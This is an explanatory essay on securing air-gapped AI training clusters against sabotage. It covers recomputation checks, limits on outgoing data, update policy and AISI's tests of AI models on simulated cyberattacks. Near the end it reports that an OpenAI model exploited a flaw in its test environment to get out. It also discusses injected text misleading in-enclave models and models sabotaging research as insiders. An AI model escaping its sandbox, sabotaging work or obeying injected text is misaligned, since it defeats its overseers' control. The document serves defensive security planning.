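All these defences try to keep an attacker out. If they fail, repeating part of the computation on a second set of machines elsewhere can still reveal sabotage. Malware like fast16 can make neighbouring computers produce the same wrong results, so the second set needs a separate network, separately built software, its own clean copy of the data and different administrators. Hardware from another supplier would also guard against a tampered chip.

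Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, which must be used in pairs, with the two devices made by different manufacturers. Their draft does not require repeating the training computation, though it covers only measures that need years of preparation.

The rarer the tampering, the more steps the owner has to check. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the owner has to check about 3/p steps chosen at random, where p is again the share of steps altered.

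| Share of steps altered | Checks needed | Share of a million-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 300 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3% |

If a step takes ten seconds on 100,000 accelerators, a separate cluster of 1,000 would need about 17 minutes to repeat it and could check roughly 85 steps a day. It would finish 300 checks in three and a half days and 3,000 in five weeks. At two dollars per accelerator-hour, it would cost $48,000 a day, compared with $4.8 million for the main cluster. These figures assume that the small cluster works as efficiently as the large one and has enough memory for the model.

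The owner would also have to save the model's state often enough to restart from the chosen steps. The checkers should choose the steps at random and keep their choice secret until the results are in, so that a saboteur can't behave well only on those steps.

Different suppliers' chips round numbers slightly differently, so their results cannot match exactly. The checkers would have to accept small differences, and a saboteur could stay within the accepted range. Averaging helps if the rounding differences vary randomly around zero. Their average over 300 checks is then about 17 times (the square root of 300) smaller than a typical single difference, while a constant push in one direction does not shrink. An owner could also repeat some steps exactly on chips of the same type, but a flaw common to that type would go unnoticed.

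After a mismatch, the owner would still need a third, independent result to tell which cluster is wrong. Recomputation also can't detect poisoned data or a malicious line of source code if both clusters use it.

### Daily work behind an air gap

Each exception weakens isolation, and an AI cluster needs many exceptions. The limit on outgoing data, for example, suits internal research better than serving customers. At 100 kilobytes per second, about 16,000 words can leave every second, which is ample for research reports but enough for only about 500 customers at a time if each receives 30 words a second. The draft standard avoids this problem by focusing on companies that use their best models internally for research. A company that also wanted to sell such a model would have to copy it to computers outside the enclave, where the strictest protections no longer apply.

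Thiergart and colleagues propose moving large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Encryption protects the files if a drive is lost or stolen, but it doesn't stop malware hidden among them. They acknowledge that the rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and speculate that sites could, for example, exchange their results by courier once a day. The alternative is a long-distance encrypted connection, but they are unsure whether anyone can secure one against the most capable states.

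Updates pose the same problem for isolated clusters as they do for factories. Installing every update gives attackers frequent chances to get in through a supplier, but waiting leaves old flaws in place. A fair compromise is to delay ordinary updates for testing and admit urgent ones sooner, though somebody has to decide which are urgent.

Investigating a suspected attack is costly too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that lost computing time complicates any decision to stop and investigate. At the rental price above, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators loses $200,000 for every idle hour. Operators can limit the loss by setting aside the suspect machine and its records for later study while the rest of the cluster keeps running.

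### AI for attackers and defenders

AI systems can already carry out simulated attacks on industrial controls. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on two simulated attacks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on an office network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

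In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model completed the office attack in three of ten attempts but failed on Cooling Tower. It got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary computers, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed the office attack six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. Companies have since released stronger models.

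AISI also measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. The next two models exceeded even the faster trend.

These tests leave out the hardest parts of covert sabotage. The model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders and is not penalized for setting off alarms. A saboteur at an isolated site has to get in first and then avoid suspicion for months. The results suggest that the purely technical work will need fewer experts, which would make such operations possible for more groups. They provide much less evidence about the need for the spies and test centrifuges that probably made Stuxnet so expensive.

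An isolated AI cluster also differs from a factory because it has capable AI models behind the air gap. Thiergart and colleagues worry that incoming text or code could mislead the models that review software or do research there. In principle, a misled model could make decisions on the spot that Stuxnet's makers had to make in advance. Nobody has published evidence of such an attack. A model might also cause trouble without an outside attacker. Perrigo describes how, when the program an OpenAI model was supposed to examine failed to start, the model found a flaw in its test environment and used it to get out. The draft standard treats models that sabotage research as a kind of insider, but it has no specific measures against them yet.

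Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances. Isolated computers may benefit less than others, because someone has to carry each patch across the air gap. Attackers can study a published patch to learn about the flaw it fixes, so slow updating becomes more dangerous as patches come out faster.

AI may also help explain old malware sooner. By one account, AI models only checked a human analysis of fast16, but models now do well on AISI's tests, which include reverse-engineering unfamiliar programs. If this work comes to take little enough effort, security companies could re-examine all their unexplained files. Those files will not include malware that exists only on isolated computers, so the computers' owners would have to search for it themselves.
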